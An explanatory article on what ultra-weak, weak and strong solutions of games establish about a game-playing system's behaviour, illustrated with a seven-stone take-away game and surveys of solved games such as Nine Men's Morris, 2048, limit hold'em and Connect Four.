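# What a complete solution of a game or task can show about an AI system's behaviour

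## What it means to solve a game, and what it could mean to solve a system

A game is solved when someone has worked out the result of best play. The most complete kind of solution, a *strong solution*, gives that result for every position the rules allow, along with a way to achieve it. A patient child can find one for tic-tac-toe, which is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Computers have produced strong solutions of games far too large to work through by hand, such as Connect Four.

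These results are of interest beyond games because engineers usually judge an artificial-intelligence system by testing it on a sample of the situations it will meet, and a sample can miss an important one. A strong solution covers every position in the game, so no sampling is needed. This does not necessarily mean that people completely understand the behaviour of a program that plays the game. Complete understanding involves several claims that can be true or false separately, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

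### Position, value and policy

The definitions apply to two-player games with a finite number of positions and no chance or hidden information, in which the players take turns and have strictly opposed interests. These include chess and checkers but not poker or backgammon.

A *position* (computer scientists also say *state*) is all the information needed to apply the rules and determine the legal moves and the result from that point on. This includes information the board doesn't show, such as whose turn it is. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote a 1913 article on chess that historians generally credit with the first theorem of game theory. In it, he counted two positions as different if a different side was to move or if one side had already castled (translated by Schwalbe and Walker, 1997, in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*). If a game has a rule that counts repetitions,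 the count is also part of the position.

The *value* of a position is the result when both sides play as well as possible from there: +1 if the player about to move can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw, and −1 if the opponent can force a win. Zermelo wanted to define this without appealing to a "perfect player", a notion he thought too psychological, so he used sets of continuations. White has a won position exactly when there is a set of continuations, all ending in a white win, that contains an answer to everything Black might try. The rules alone therefore determine a position's value, regardless of how any human or machine plays.

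Modern accounts usually compute values by *backward induction*. The rules give the values of finished positions. Next come the positions from which every move ends the game, then those from which every move leads to a position that already has a value, and so on back to the start. If T(s, a) is the position that results from making move a in position s, then the value of an unfinished position is

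v(s) = the largest of −v(T(s, a)) over all legal moves a.

The minus sign is there because the turn passes, and a position's value to the player about to move is the negative of its value to the player who has just moved. For games in which positions can repeat forever, programmers use a variant called *retrograde analysis*. It also works backwards from finished positions, and it scores any position it never reaches according to the game's own rules, usually as a draw.

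Schwalbe and Walker found no backward induction in Zermelo's paper, though textbooks often credit him with it. The earliest proof by that method they know of is in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and the first work to mention Zermelo in connection with it is a 1953 paper by Harold Kuhn. Zermelo was more interested in how long a win can take. He claimed that the winning side never needs more moves than the game has positions, since a player who returns to a position could have played the later move the first time. Dénes König found a gap in this argument (Black might not repeat the same reply), and László Kalmár fixed it soon afterwards. The most relevant result here is Kuhn's own theorem. Etessami's *Games of Perfect Information* states it as follows: every finite game of perfect information, with any number of players, has an equilibrium in pure strategies (strategies with no random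 choices), and it remains an equilibrium from every position onward.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a move for each position; game theorists call it a strategy. The standard definition, which Apt and Simon use in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, covers every position where the player might have to move, including positions that the policy's own earlier moves rule out. The difference between a weak and a strong solution depends on whether the policy has to cover those positions.

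An *optimal move* keeps the value of the position for the player who makes it. So a policy p is optimal when, at every position s,

−v(T(s, p(s))) = v(s).

The right side of the equation is what the player had before moving, and the left side is what the player has afterwards. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) uses it to check game-playing neural networks one position at a time.

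The equation looks only one move ahead, yet a guarantee about the whole game follows from it. A player who satisfies it never lowers the value of their own prospects. The opponent's moves cannot lower it either, because v already assumes the opponent's best replies. When play ends, the result is therefore at least the value the player started with. (If positions can recur, the player also has to make progress, since it is possible to wander among won positions without ever winning.)

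### Seven stones

Two players start with seven stones on a table and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last stone wins. Both players have the same moves and the same aim, so a position's value to the player about to move depends only on how many stones are left.

With no stones left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With one, two or three, the player to move takes them all and wins. Four is a lost position, because every move leaves one, two or three stones, and the opponent wins from there. Five, six and seven are won positions, because the player to move can leave exactly four.

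| Stones left | Value to the player about to move | Optimal moves | Move of a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | take 1 | take 1 |
| 2 | +1 | take 2 | take 2 |
| 3 | +1 | take 3 | take 3 |
| 4 | −1 | take 1, 2 or 3 | take 3 |
| 5 | +1 | take 1 | take 3 (loses) |
| 6 | +1 | take 2 | take 3 (loses) |
| 7 | +1 | take 3 | take 3 |

The last column is for a greedy player, who always takes as many stones as the rules allow. The position with six stones illustrates the optimality condition. Taking two stones leaves four, and v(4) is −1, so the move is worth +1, which equals v(6). Taking three leaves three, and v(3) is +1, so the greedy player's move is worth −1 and turns a winning position into a losing one.

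Every position in the table except four has exactly one winning move. At four all three moves lose, so all three are optimal. Exactly three policies therefore satisfy the condition everywhere. They have the same value at every position and differ only in the move they make at four. The number of optimal policies grows quickly with the number of stones. With forty stones there are ten lost positions (the multiples of four), each with three equally good moves, and hence 3¹⁰ = 59,049 optimal policies.

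Ties like this are normal. Apt and Simon therefore present backward induction as a nondeterministic algorithm that may pick any of several equally good moves. A textbook theorem that Schwalbe and Walker quote guarantees a single solution if no player gets the same payoff at two different endings of the game. A game whose only results are win, draw and loss cannot meet that condition once it has more than three endings.

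*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) breaks ties between optimal moves with a fixed rule, such as an ordering of the moves, which picks out one "canonical" optimal move at each position and leaves all the values unchanged. In klx's (2021) forum thread *What exactly does "weakly" and "strongly" solved games mean*, Rein Halbersma proposed the name "ultra-strongly solved" for a game with a strategy of optimal length. H. G. Muller replied that this is the strong solution of another game, one in which a slower win counts as a worse result. Taking length into account would not break the tie at four stones, because the winner clears the table on the next move whatever the loser takes.

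### Ultra-weak, weak and strong

*Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) established the terms that most of the field still uses. Allis took two of them from Paul Colley and one from Donald Michie.

- A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when someone has determined the value of the starting position, whether or not anyone knows how to achieve it.
- It is *weakly solved* when there is also a policy for each side that secures at least that value from the starting position, using reasonable computing resources.
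- It is *strongly solved* when there is a way to achieve the value from every legal position, again using reasonable resources.

The standard example of an ultra-weak solution is the one for Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning policy. Suppose the second player had one. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that policy as if moving second. If the policy's next move was the cell where the ignored stone already lies, the first player could place another stone in any empty cell. An extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is impossible because only one player can win. The first player must therefore have the winning policy.

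This is the *strategy-stealing* argument, due to John Nash. Heule and Rothkrantz date it to 1949 in *Solving games*, while Müller (2023) dates it to 1952 in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*. It establishes the value of Hex on boards of every size but does not identify any good moves, because the policy that the first player "steals" does not exist. Finding actual moves has taken decades of computation. Müller's survey lists strong solutions for boards up to six by six. The largest board it lists is ten by ten, where researchers in 2013 determined the outcome of an opening in the centre.

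In the seven-stone game, a weak solution needs moves for the first player only at 7, 3, 2 and 1. The first player takes three, leaving four. The opponent then leaves three, two or one, and the first player takes the rest. The solution need not contain any move for 4, 5 or 6. The second player is in a losing position from the start, so any legal play secures at least the game's value for that player, which is a loss.

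The greedy player wins every time it goes first from seven stones, against any opponent, so its moves are a weak solution for the first player. But it blunders when five or six stones are left. If it goes second and the opponent takes one stone, leaving six, the greedy player takes three and lets the opponent win. Allis makes the same point about tic-tac-toe. A player who has weakly solved it has to draw every game, but does not have to beat an opponent who makes a losing mistake. He observes that a program with a weak solution will never lose a match in which the players take each side equally often, though it may show no skill when playing the losing side. He still considered a weak solution enough to call a game solved.

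Definitions of a solution vary slightly. Heule and Rothkrantz give a version in which a weak solution needs a strategy for the first player only. This makes no difference in the stones game, but it matters in a drawn game. A strategy with which the first player never loses shows only that the game's value is at least a draw for that player. Showing that the first player cannot force a win also requires a strategy with which the second player never loses.

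A strong solution covers all seven positions of the stones, and as the table shows, three different policies satisfy it. Any strong solution contains a weak one. Any weak solution also gives the game's value, which is the result when the program that solved the game plays both sides once. Takizawa has proposed a level in between, called semi-strong, which covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player sticks to the canonical optimal moves. It leaves out positions that can be reached only if both players make mistakes, or at least non-canonical moves. Five stones with the first player to move is one of these, since to reach it the first player has to take one stone instead of three, and the second has to take one instead of two. (In this little game the omission makes no difference, because the optimal move at five is the same for either player.) Takizawa describes the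 differences between the levels as differences in the "scope of certification", which seems the right way to think about all of them, since each solution certifies only a particular set of positions.

These definitions need the phrase about reasonable resources to exclude games that can be solved only in principle. Backward induction works for every finite game. A program that searches the entire game tree of chess before each move takes only a few lines to write, and mathematically it is an optimal policy. Allis points out that, without the resource condition, chess would therefore count as weakly solved. By the same reasoning it would also be strongly solved, since the program can start from any position, and so would every other finite game. But no existing machine could finish the search. Allis had in mind a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes of thinking time per move, and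 admitted that the figure was open to discussion. Heule and Rothkrantz add that the threshold rises as hardware improves. Whether a game counts as solved therefore depends partly on the hardware available at the time, although the game's value stays the same.

### From games to systems

Every definition so far applies to a game. "Connect Four is strongly solved" describes Connect Four and what people can compute, and it would remain true even if every program that plays the game played it badly.

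Garrido Merchán's study shows how easily solving a game can be confused with solving a system. He had a language model write out every weight of ten small game-playing networks from the rules alone, without any training. For six of the games, he then checked the network's move at every position that could arise, up to 104,399 per game, against an *oracle*, an independently written program that gives exact values. The oracle alone was enough to solve these games, though he calls them "strongly solved by the construction and its independent oracle jointly". The check added the separate finding that a particular network satisfies the optimality condition at every position. Oracles also strongly solve two chess endgames in the study, but the networks built for those endgames succeeded in 0.57 and 9.13 per cent of cases in full adversarial play.

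So what would it mean to solve the *system*? There are at least five claims one might want to make.

1. The *value claim*: the result of best play is known. In the stones, the player who faces seven can force a win. This is the only one of the five that involves no particular player.
2. The *guarantee claim*: this particular player never does worse than the value. The greedy player satisfies it in every game that starts from seven stones with the greedy player to move, and fails it in games that start from five or six.
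3. The *move claim*: the move this particular player makes in every position is known. For the greedy player it is, and the last column of the table lists all seven moves.
4. The *explanation claim*: there is a description of why the player moves as it does that is much shorter than a list of its moves. A player might work by dividing the number of stones by four and taking the remainder, or one stone if there is no remainder. That description is as short for four million stones as for seven.
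5. The *deployment claim*: the running system, in its real setting, behaves as the analysed one does. Suppose someone sets up an optimal player at a table where the custom is that whoever takes the last stone *loses*. From seven it takes three, as it should under the rules of the analysis. The opponent takes three more, one stone remains, and the optimal player has to pick it up.

The guarantee claim and the move claim can each hold without the other, so the list does not run in order from the weakest claim to the strongest.

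Suppose a program plays the stones game by backward induction and breaks ties by a rule its owner will not disclose. A proof that the induction is correct shows that the program is optimal at every position. It does not show which move the program will make with four stones left, or which of 59,049 policies it follows with forty stones. The proof is least informative in lost positions, where every legal move is optimal, so knowing that a player is optimal does not help predict its next move. In a drawn position, it does not help predict which of the moves that keep the draw the player will choose, however different those moves may look on the board.

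For the opposite case, take a player who always removes one stone. We know every move it will make, but we need the values to tell whether those moves are good. The player satisfies the optimality condition at 1, 4 and 5 and violates it at 2, 3, 6 and 7. Checking this takes a minute in such a small game. In chess, we can run a deterministic program on any position to see its move, but no one can say in general whether that move preserves the value, because no one has the values.

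That example also suggests that the move claim needs some equivalent of Allis's clause about resources. Without one, the moves of any deterministic program would count as "known" as soon as somebody had a copy to run, just as chess would count as solved because one could in principle search the whole tree. People usually want to know something about all the moves at once, for example that the program never makes a certain kind of move. Running the program on one position after another can establish that only if there are few enough positions to get through.

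Even when every value is known, games differ greatly in how well general rules can explain exact play. Garrido Merchán measured this roughly. After the language model had written whatever general rules it could find for a game, he counted how many exceptions per thousand positions a table still had to store to make the network's play exact. Nim, a game of taking objects from piles that is related to the seven stones, needed none, and tic-tac-toe needed 17.7. The two chess endgames needed the full thousand, because the only exact network he obtained was a stored table with one entry for each position. He notes that these counts are upper limits, and someone may still find a shorter description. Until then, anyone who asks why the exact player chose a certain move in one of those endgames can look up that the move keeps the value, but has no shorter rule to explain it.

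## What a solution implies, in theory, for a player that follows it

We first consider what we could conclude if a solution were correct and a player always made a move it prescribes. In practice, solutions can contain errors, and programs can fail to follow them.

### Starting at the beginning and starting anywhere

A weak solution keeps the game within a set of positions that includes the starting position. On the player's turn, the policy chooses a move that stays in the set, and on the opponent's turn, every legal reply stays in it too. No finished position in the set is worse for the player than the value of the starting position. The player therefore never ends up with less than the starting value, which is the guarantee claim. A weak solution is enough to establish this claim for a player who always begins at the starting position and never departs from the policy.

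Both conditions matter. If somebody asks the player to take over a game at move twenty, or an operator enters the wrong move, the position may be outside the set, and a weak solution need not contain a move for it.

A strong solution provides a separate guarantee for each position. If a player is following one in a drawn game and a faulty connection sends a losing move instead of the intended one, the player is no longer protected against a loss. If the opponent later blunders and the position becomes a draw again, the player cannot lose unless the connection fails a second time. In general, the player's result is at least the value of the position from which they last began to follow the solution without interruption. While they keep following it, the opponent's moves can only preserve this minimum or, if they are mistakes, raise it.

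A strong solution gives a player guarantees only in the positions it covers. In *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, Gévay and Danner (2014) studied a board game in which each player places nine stones on 24 points and then slides them along the lines, removing an enemy stone for every row of three. The game is a draw, and a strong solution of it covers the 27 billion positions that can arise from the standard start. They also calculated the results when players begin with three to twelve stones each, which brought the total to 284 billion positions. With eleven stones each, the player who moves first loses. A player with only the standard solution has no guarantee in that game, although the board and the moves are the same.

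In games where positions can recur, a player also needs a way to avoid circling among won positions forever. Gévay and Danner point out that choosing at random among the winning moves could make the game take far too long. The usual remedy is to store, for every won or lost position, the number of moves to the end when the winner hurries and the loser delays. A winner who always picks the winning move that leads to the smallest number gets closer to the end every turn, whatever the loser does, so the win is guaranteed within a known number of moves. In standard Nine Men's Morris, the longest forced win takes 206 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

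### Which of the optimal moves?

Knowing that a player is optimal may not tell us which move it will make. Morabaraba is a relative of Nine Men's Morris with twelve stones each and a slightly different board, and Gévay and Danner found that the player who moves first can force a win. Of the 24 points where the first stone can go, twelve keep the win and the other twelve allow the opponent to force a draw. Four of the winning points lead to a win in 49 moves, and eight lead to a win in 69. If we know only that a player is optimal, we can therefore narrow its first move to twelve points. If we also know that it prefers quick wins, we can narrow it to four.

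Distance to a win does not help a player choose a move in a drawn position, because neither side can force a win. In a lost position, every legal move is optimal because they all lose. A player who resists as long as possible there is following an extra preference for delaying the loss, since the position's value records only a win, draw or loss.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses solved chess endgames to count human mistakes, and labels a move as an error only if it worsens the position's value for the player who makes it. All optimal players therefore have an error rate of zero, even two who choose different moves whenever a position has more than one optimal move.

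### Playing for more than the value

The choice among optimal moves can make a large practical difference. Gévay and Danner report that a program using only the strong solution of Nine Men's Morris draws many games even against novices. Because the program treats all draws as equal, it readily enters drawn positions where an ordinary player in its place would lose after one mistake and the opponent is in no danger.

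Their alternative is an *ultra-strong* solution, which keeps the value of every position and is also meant to improve the chances of getting more than that value against an opponent who makes mistakes. (Halbersma proposed the same name for something different, a strategy of optimal length.) Their program takes the shortest route in won positions and delays the loss as long as it can in lost ones, but the new part is how it handles draws.

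Gévay and Danner group positions by how many stones each side has on the board and how many it still has to place. They score each group by the proportion of its positions that are wins, counting a draw as half a win, and rank the groups by score. A drawn position gets the rank of the group in which the game will settle if both sides keep making the best moves by this ranking. Six stones against three ranks highly because, when the side with six is to move, 40 per cent of the positions are wins and the rest are draws. Since drawn positions throughout the game are ranked this way, the program can steer towards six against three many moves ahead, and Gévay and Danner say that its opponents almost always make a mistake before they get there.

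This was tested in matches of at least 200 games against a conventional game-playing program that made mistakes. The players alternated sides, and the number of positions the program could examine before each move was varied.

| Positions the opponent examined per move | Wins with the strong solution | Wins with draws ranked by proportion of wins | Wins with draws ranked by difference in stones |
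|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000–200,000 | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| 200,000–400,000 | 21% | 42% | 51% |
| 400,000–800,000 | 17% | 28% | 36% |
| 800,000–1,600,000 | 12% | 25% | 32% |

In online games against players with the title of master, the ultra-strong program won 18 of 36 and the strong program won 11 of 47.

All three programs are guaranteed never to lose from the starting position. The extra wins come entirely from choices that the strong solution leaves open, and no theorem shows that the ranking is the right one. Gévay and Danner expected the proportion of wins to be the better guide, but the plain difference in stones did better in three of the four matches. They also thought their formula ranked eight stones against nine too highly, and the program won more often after they lowered that rank by hand. So "ultra-strong", unlike "strong", describes how a program fares against the opponents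 it was tested against.

In Morabaraba the method hardly helped. Less than 5 per cent of positions are draws, and the second player starts in a losing position. Although the program was an optimal player, when it played second it usually either lost or went straight from a losing position to a winning one after the opponent made a mistake.

Even an ultra-strong player can win less often than it might, because it only chooses among moves that keep the game's value. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, describes a game in which the first player chooses between Safe, which ends in a draw, and Risky, which gives the opponent several replies. One reply wins for the opponent and the others lose, so Safe is the optimal move. But if there are ten replies and the opponent picks one at random, Risky wins nine games out of ten on average and Safe wins none. Optimal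 play is the best a player can do against an opponent who will find the right reply. Against anyone else it only guarantees the game's value, so a player who wants as many wins as possible needs to know something about the opponent.

Seven also puts the players on a clock. While one player thinks, only that player's time runs, but both can use the time to prepare. In one example, an attack takes two units of thought to prepare, and waiting for a third gives the opponent time to find the defence. The right move is to attack after exactly two units, though without a clock the attack would achieve nothing. A solution of the board game does not cover this timed game, because a position now includes the time each player has left and how far each has got in their analysis.

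### What a position has to remember

Some chess rules depend on earlier moves, even without a clock. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Since July 2014 the game has also ended automatically at the fifth occurrence, or after 75 such moves by each side. *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws* (2026) proves that no game can now last more than 17,697 moves, counting each player's moves separately. Under these rules, a complete position includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move and a record of the positions that have occurred since then.

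If a solution of chess leaves out the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, some of its values will be wrong. Suppose a player can force checkmate from a certain endgame, but only by a route that includes sixty moves in a row with no capture or pawn move. An analysis based only on the pieces gives this as a win, but under the fifty-move rule the opponent can claim a draw on the way. Programmers call this a *cursed win* for the first player and a *blessed loss* for the other. *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, in the documentation for the widely used software library python-chess, describes a function that returns 2 for a real win, 1 for a cursed win and 0 for an ordinary draw, with negative numbers for the losing side. The endgame tables it reads take the fifty-move rule into account, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* explains.

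*Assessing Human Error* leaves out the drawing rules because they have almost no effect on its statistics. That is reasonable for counting mistakes over many games. But a guarantee must hold in every position, so a single cursed win breaks it.

Seven argues that the repetition rule does not change the value of chess. If a player has a forced win and always takes the shortest route, every position is closer to checkmate than the one before, so none occurs twice. A player who can only hold a draw is not harmed by a rule that creates more draws. This reasoning assumes that the player has followed the solution from the start. If someone takes over a winning position partway through a game, the shortest route may pass through a position that has already occurred twice, and the opponent can then claim a draw. A table that covers every arrangement of the pieces would give the wrong value in that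 case, because the value also depends on which positions have already occurred.

Leaving out history can also make the solution itself wrong. To save time, a program searching a game stores the result for each position it analyses and reuses it when it reaches the same position by another route. If the result depended on a repetition along the first route, it may be false along the second. This is called the *graph-history interaction problem*. Kishimoto and Müller (2004) explain it in *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem* with a game of eight positions, A to H, in which a repetition counts as a loss for the first player.

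At A, the first player can go to B or C. At B, the opponent can go to D, which is lost for the first player, or to E. At E, the first player can go to G and win, or to H, where the opponent's only move leads back to E. C leads only to F, and F only to H.

Suppose a program searches the route A, B, E, H first. It finds that H leads back to E, which is a repetition, and stores H as a loss. It also finds that the opponent can answer B with D, so B is a loss. Then it tries A, C, F, H. It looks up H, finds a loss, and concludes that C, and therefore A, is also a loss. But E has not occurred on this route, so the game can continue from H to E and then to G, which makes A a win.

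When chess programmers first noticed this problem, they mostly ignored it. *The Graph-History Interaction* (Campbell, 1985) shows a chess position in which a program misses a win because it has stored a draw that came from a repetition in a different sequence of moves. On a number of test positions, however, Campbell saw no significant difference between programs with and without a remedy. An occasional false entry may not matter much if a program only has to play well, but it can matter a great deal if the program's output is supposed to be a proof.

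Kishimoto and Müller measured how often the problem led to invalid results by running a search program on 200 checkers positions. When the program ignored history, it reported solving 144 of them, but 18 of those results relied on an invalid proof that the first player could not win. Their remedy stores separate results for different routes to a position when a repetition is involved, and replays the earlier proof along the new route before using its result. With this remedy, the program solved 143 positions, all correctly, and did slightly less work on the problems they compared. Earlier researchers working on Go had avoided the problem by storing a separate result for every route to every position, which made their searches over a thousand times larger on a four-by-four board. On his web page *The Graph History Interaction (GHI) Problem*, last updated in 2009, Müller describes the more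 efficient remedy as instrumental in solving checkers.

### Chance

In a game with dice or random tiles, the value of a position is an average. Backward induction still works, and it still takes the best option wherever the player chooses, but at each roll or draw it averages the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

*Strongly Solving 2048₄ₓ₃* (Kaneko and Yamashita, 2025) gives a complete solution of a small version of the video game 2048. A single player slides numbered tiles around a board of twelve cells instead of the usual sixteen. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one tile with double the number, and that new number is added to the score. After every move, a new tile appears in a random empty cell. It is a 2 with 90% probability and a 4 otherwise. The game ends when no move is possible.

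This game has 1,152,817,492,752 reachable positions. Kaneko and Yamashita solved it on one 16-core computer by grouping positions by the sum of their tiles. Sliding and merging leave the sum unchanged, and each new tile adds 2 or 4, so they could process one sum at a time and keep only a few groups in memory. They listed the positions from the lowest sum up in about 25 hours, then calculated their values from the highest sum down in about 40. From the most common start, with two 2s on the board, optimal play scores 50,724.26 on average.

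An optimal player averages 50,724 points, and no other policy has a higher average, but the score in any particular game can be higher or lower. To show how much luck matters, Kaneko and Yamashita calculated that the average would rise to about 82,706 if every new tile landed in the most helpful cell. The policy with the best average may not give the best chance of making a 2048 tile or the best score in an unlucky game. All the legal first moves are equally good, so the solution does not favour any of them.

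In a two-player game with chance, an optimal player can lose to a poor one. The inventor of hypergammon, a version of backgammon with three pieces a side, strongly solved it, but someone who plays it perfectly will still lose some games to a beginner who rolls well. One lost game is therefore no evidence of a mistake, whereas in a game without chance, losing from a drawn position always means the player made one.

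### Hidden information

In poker, players cannot see each other's cards, so the value of a hand depends on what the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on how the opponent bets. A pair of sevens facing a raise is probably behind if the opponent raises only with strong cards, but it may be well ahead if the opponent often bluffs. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, therefore did not claim a strong solution. They observe that Allis's definition of one does not apply to games with hidden information, because positions after the start have no unique value.

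A weak solution still makes sense in a game with hidden information. A strategy in such a game gives the probability of each available action in every situation the player can tell apart. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better on average by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same average result, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a two-player game gets at least this value on average against any opponent.

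The strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed is only approximately an equilibrium, so they had to measure how far off it was. The *exploitability* of a strategy is

value of the game − average result against the opponent who does best against it.

A strategy's exploitability is the most an opponent can win from it on average, beyond what they could win against perfect play. An exact equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. "Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved" describes a strategy that comes close to this in a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ situations where a player must decide. A program played against itself for 1,579 rounds, shifting after each round towards the actions that would have done better. This took 68.5 days on 200 computers and reduced the strategy's exploitability to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit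 of stakes) per hand. The dealer's advantage in the game is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

They describe the game as "essentially weakly solved", and the word "essentially" rests on a calculation about a lifetime of play. Suppose someone plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, every day for seventy years, and always uses the best possible strategy against the program. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of one hand varies with a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the average result over n hands varies with a standard deviation of 5/√n. To be 95 per cent confident that the program was not an exact solution, the opponent would have to see an average gain of at least

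1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand.

The program's exploitability is just below this level, so even against the opponent best able to exploit it, the program has at least a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead after seventy years of play.

This is a sensible standard for one human opponent, but it concerns what the opponent could detect, not how much the program would lose. Over those 61 million hands, the program's expected loss is about 60,000 big blinds, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. A thousand copies of a software opponent, each playing at the same pace, would play a lifetime of hands in 26 days.

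Knowing the whole strategy reveals how often the program takes each action in a given situation, but not always what it will do next, because it often chooses at random. For example, when the program is the dealer and acts first, it matches the current bet instead of raising or folding 0.06 per cent of the time. Bowling and colleagues add that other equilibria might play differently. An equilibrium strategy also need not take full advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

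### Three or more players

The guarantee no longer holds with three players, even in games without chance or hidden information. Kuhn's theorem still ensures that an equilibrium exists, but a player who follows an equilibrium policy may receive less than their payoff at that equilibrium.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla are dividing three coins. Ann can stop, in which case they get one each. Or she can pass the decision to Ben, who keeps one coin and gives the other two to either Ann or Carla.

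| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann passes, Ben gives to Ann | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann passes, Ben gives to Carla | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ben gets one coin whatever happens, so both of his choices are optimal for him. If he would give the coins to Ann, her best move is to pass. If he would give them to Carla, Ann's best move is to stop. Both cases are equilibria, and backward induction allows either. Suppose that Ann follows the policy from the equilibrium in which she passes, and Ben follows the one in which he favours Carla. Neither has made a mistake, since each is playing an equilibrium policy, but Ann gets nothing when she could have guaranteed herself one coin by stopping.

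When two players' interests are strictly opposed, moves that are equally good for Ben are equally bad for Ann, so she need not care which he picks. With a third player, Carla, two moves can be equally good for Ben even though one of them leaves Ann with nothing. Ben might favour Carla over Ann because of a coin toss, because a programmer listed Carla first, or because he and Carla have agreed to share the money.

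Ann can still find a policy with a guarantee if she treats Ben and Carla as a single opponent who wants her to have as little as possible. That makes it a two-player game again, and in its solution she stops and takes her one coin. She is then sure of one coin but will never get two, even if Ben would have been glad to give them to her.

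## How games have been solved, and what each solution covers

A player can rely on these guarantees only if somebody has computed a solution. One basic method starts at the end of the game and works backwards through every position. The other starts at the beginning and works forwards, skipping as much as it can. The largest results combine the two methods, and how they combine them largely determines which positions the solution covers.

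### Working backwards

Retrograde analysis needs a list of all the positions in a game and the number of legal moves from each. The program first labels the finished positions. It then takes each newly labelled position in turn and looks at its predecessors, the positions that can reach it in one move.

- If the labelled position is lost for the player about to move, every predecessor is a win, because the player there can leave the opponent in the lost position.
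- If the labelled position is a win, the move that leads to it is a bad one, and the program subtracts one from the predecessor's count. When a count reaches zero, every move from that position is bad, and the program labels it a loss.

The program stops when it has no new labels to process. In most games, all the positions that still have no label are draws.

In the seven-stone game, a player facing four stones has three legal moves, and each leaves the opponent in a won position. The position's count therefore falls from three to zero, and the program labels it a loss. This makes the positions with five, six and seven stones wins.

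Now suppose that a player may put one stone back instead of taking any, as long as some have already been taken. One, two and three stones are still wins. But four now has a fourth move, to five, so its count of unresolved moves stops at one. The program cannot mark four as a loss until it has marked five as a win, which it cannot do until it has marked four as a loss. Six and seven are left unresolved in the same way, so four to seven are all draws, even though seven was a win for the first player without the extra rule.

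The leftover positions are draws. None of them has a move to a lost position, because the program would then have labelled it a win. Each has at least one move to another leftover position, because otherwise its count would have reached zero. Either player can therefore keep the game going forever without losing.

In the version Müller describes, the program finds all the wins and losses in one move, then those in two moves, and so on, so the round in which it labels a position also gives that position's distance from the end of the game.

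This method yields a strong solution, but it has to evaluate every position. Programmers make this manageable by dividing the positions into groups that play can enter in only one order. In awari, players sow 48 stones around a board, and captured stones never return. John Romein and Henri Bal therefore solved all the positions with one stone, then those with two, and so on up to 48. According to Müller's survey, the computation covered 889,063,398,406 positions on 144 processors, and the game is a draw. The survey also lists Pentago, a first-player win with about 3 × 10¹⁵ positions, which was solved on a Cray supercomputer.

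### Working forwards

A forward search builds a *proof tree* from the starting position. A tree proving that the first player can at least draw needs only one good move for each of that player's turns, but it must include every legal move for each of the opponent's turns. Proving that the game is exactly a draw also requires a second tree with the roles reversed.

A proof tree needs only one move on half the turns, which greatly reduces the number of games to check. A game that lasts ten turns, with ten legal moves at each, can be played in 10¹⁰ ways, but a proof tree contains only 10⁵ of them. In general, with b moves per turn and d turns, the number falls from bᵈ to about bᵈᐟ².

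Nobody knows in advance which move is the good one, so *alpha-beta search* keeps track of the best result each side has already secured. Suppose the program has found a move that draws for White and starts to examine a second move. If it finds a winning reply for Black, it can drop the second move without examining Black's other replies, because White already has a better option. The search gets close to the ideal bᵈᐟ² only if it tends to try the best moves first.

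*Proof-number search* instead looks for the proof that takes the least work. It gives each unsettled position a proof number, a lower bound on how many more positions the program must settle to complete the proof there. When the side we are trying to help is to move, one successful move is enough, so the position gets the smallest proof number among its moves. When the opponent is to move, the program must answer every reply, so it adds the numbers up. If the opponent has three replies with proof numbers 1, 2 and 4, the position gets 7. If another line has a proof number of 3, the program works on that line first. It therefore favours lines in which the opponent has few choices.

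Müller points out that solving a game is a different task from playing it well. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned by playing against themselves, can ignore most of the moves available to either side. A solver must account for every move the losing side could make, so it also has to settle a huge number of positions that would almost never occur in a real game. Evaluating a neural network at each of these positions also takes time, which is one reason strong programs of this kind have not led directly to new solutions.

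### A table for every position: Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each six cells high, and try to line up four of their own. James Allen solved it in 1988, and Victor Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. In 1995 John Tromp released a database with the result of every position with eight discs on the board. A search could find the result of any later position in seconds, so the game was in effect strongly solved. But nobody had a table of all 4,531,985,219,092 positions, and many thought that building one was infeasible.

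Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, describes how he produced a table that strongly solves the game, using a single processor core for 47 hours and 128 GB of memory. The table takes up 89.6 GB, or about fifty positions per byte. It can be this compact because it stores sets of positions instead of listing them one by one.

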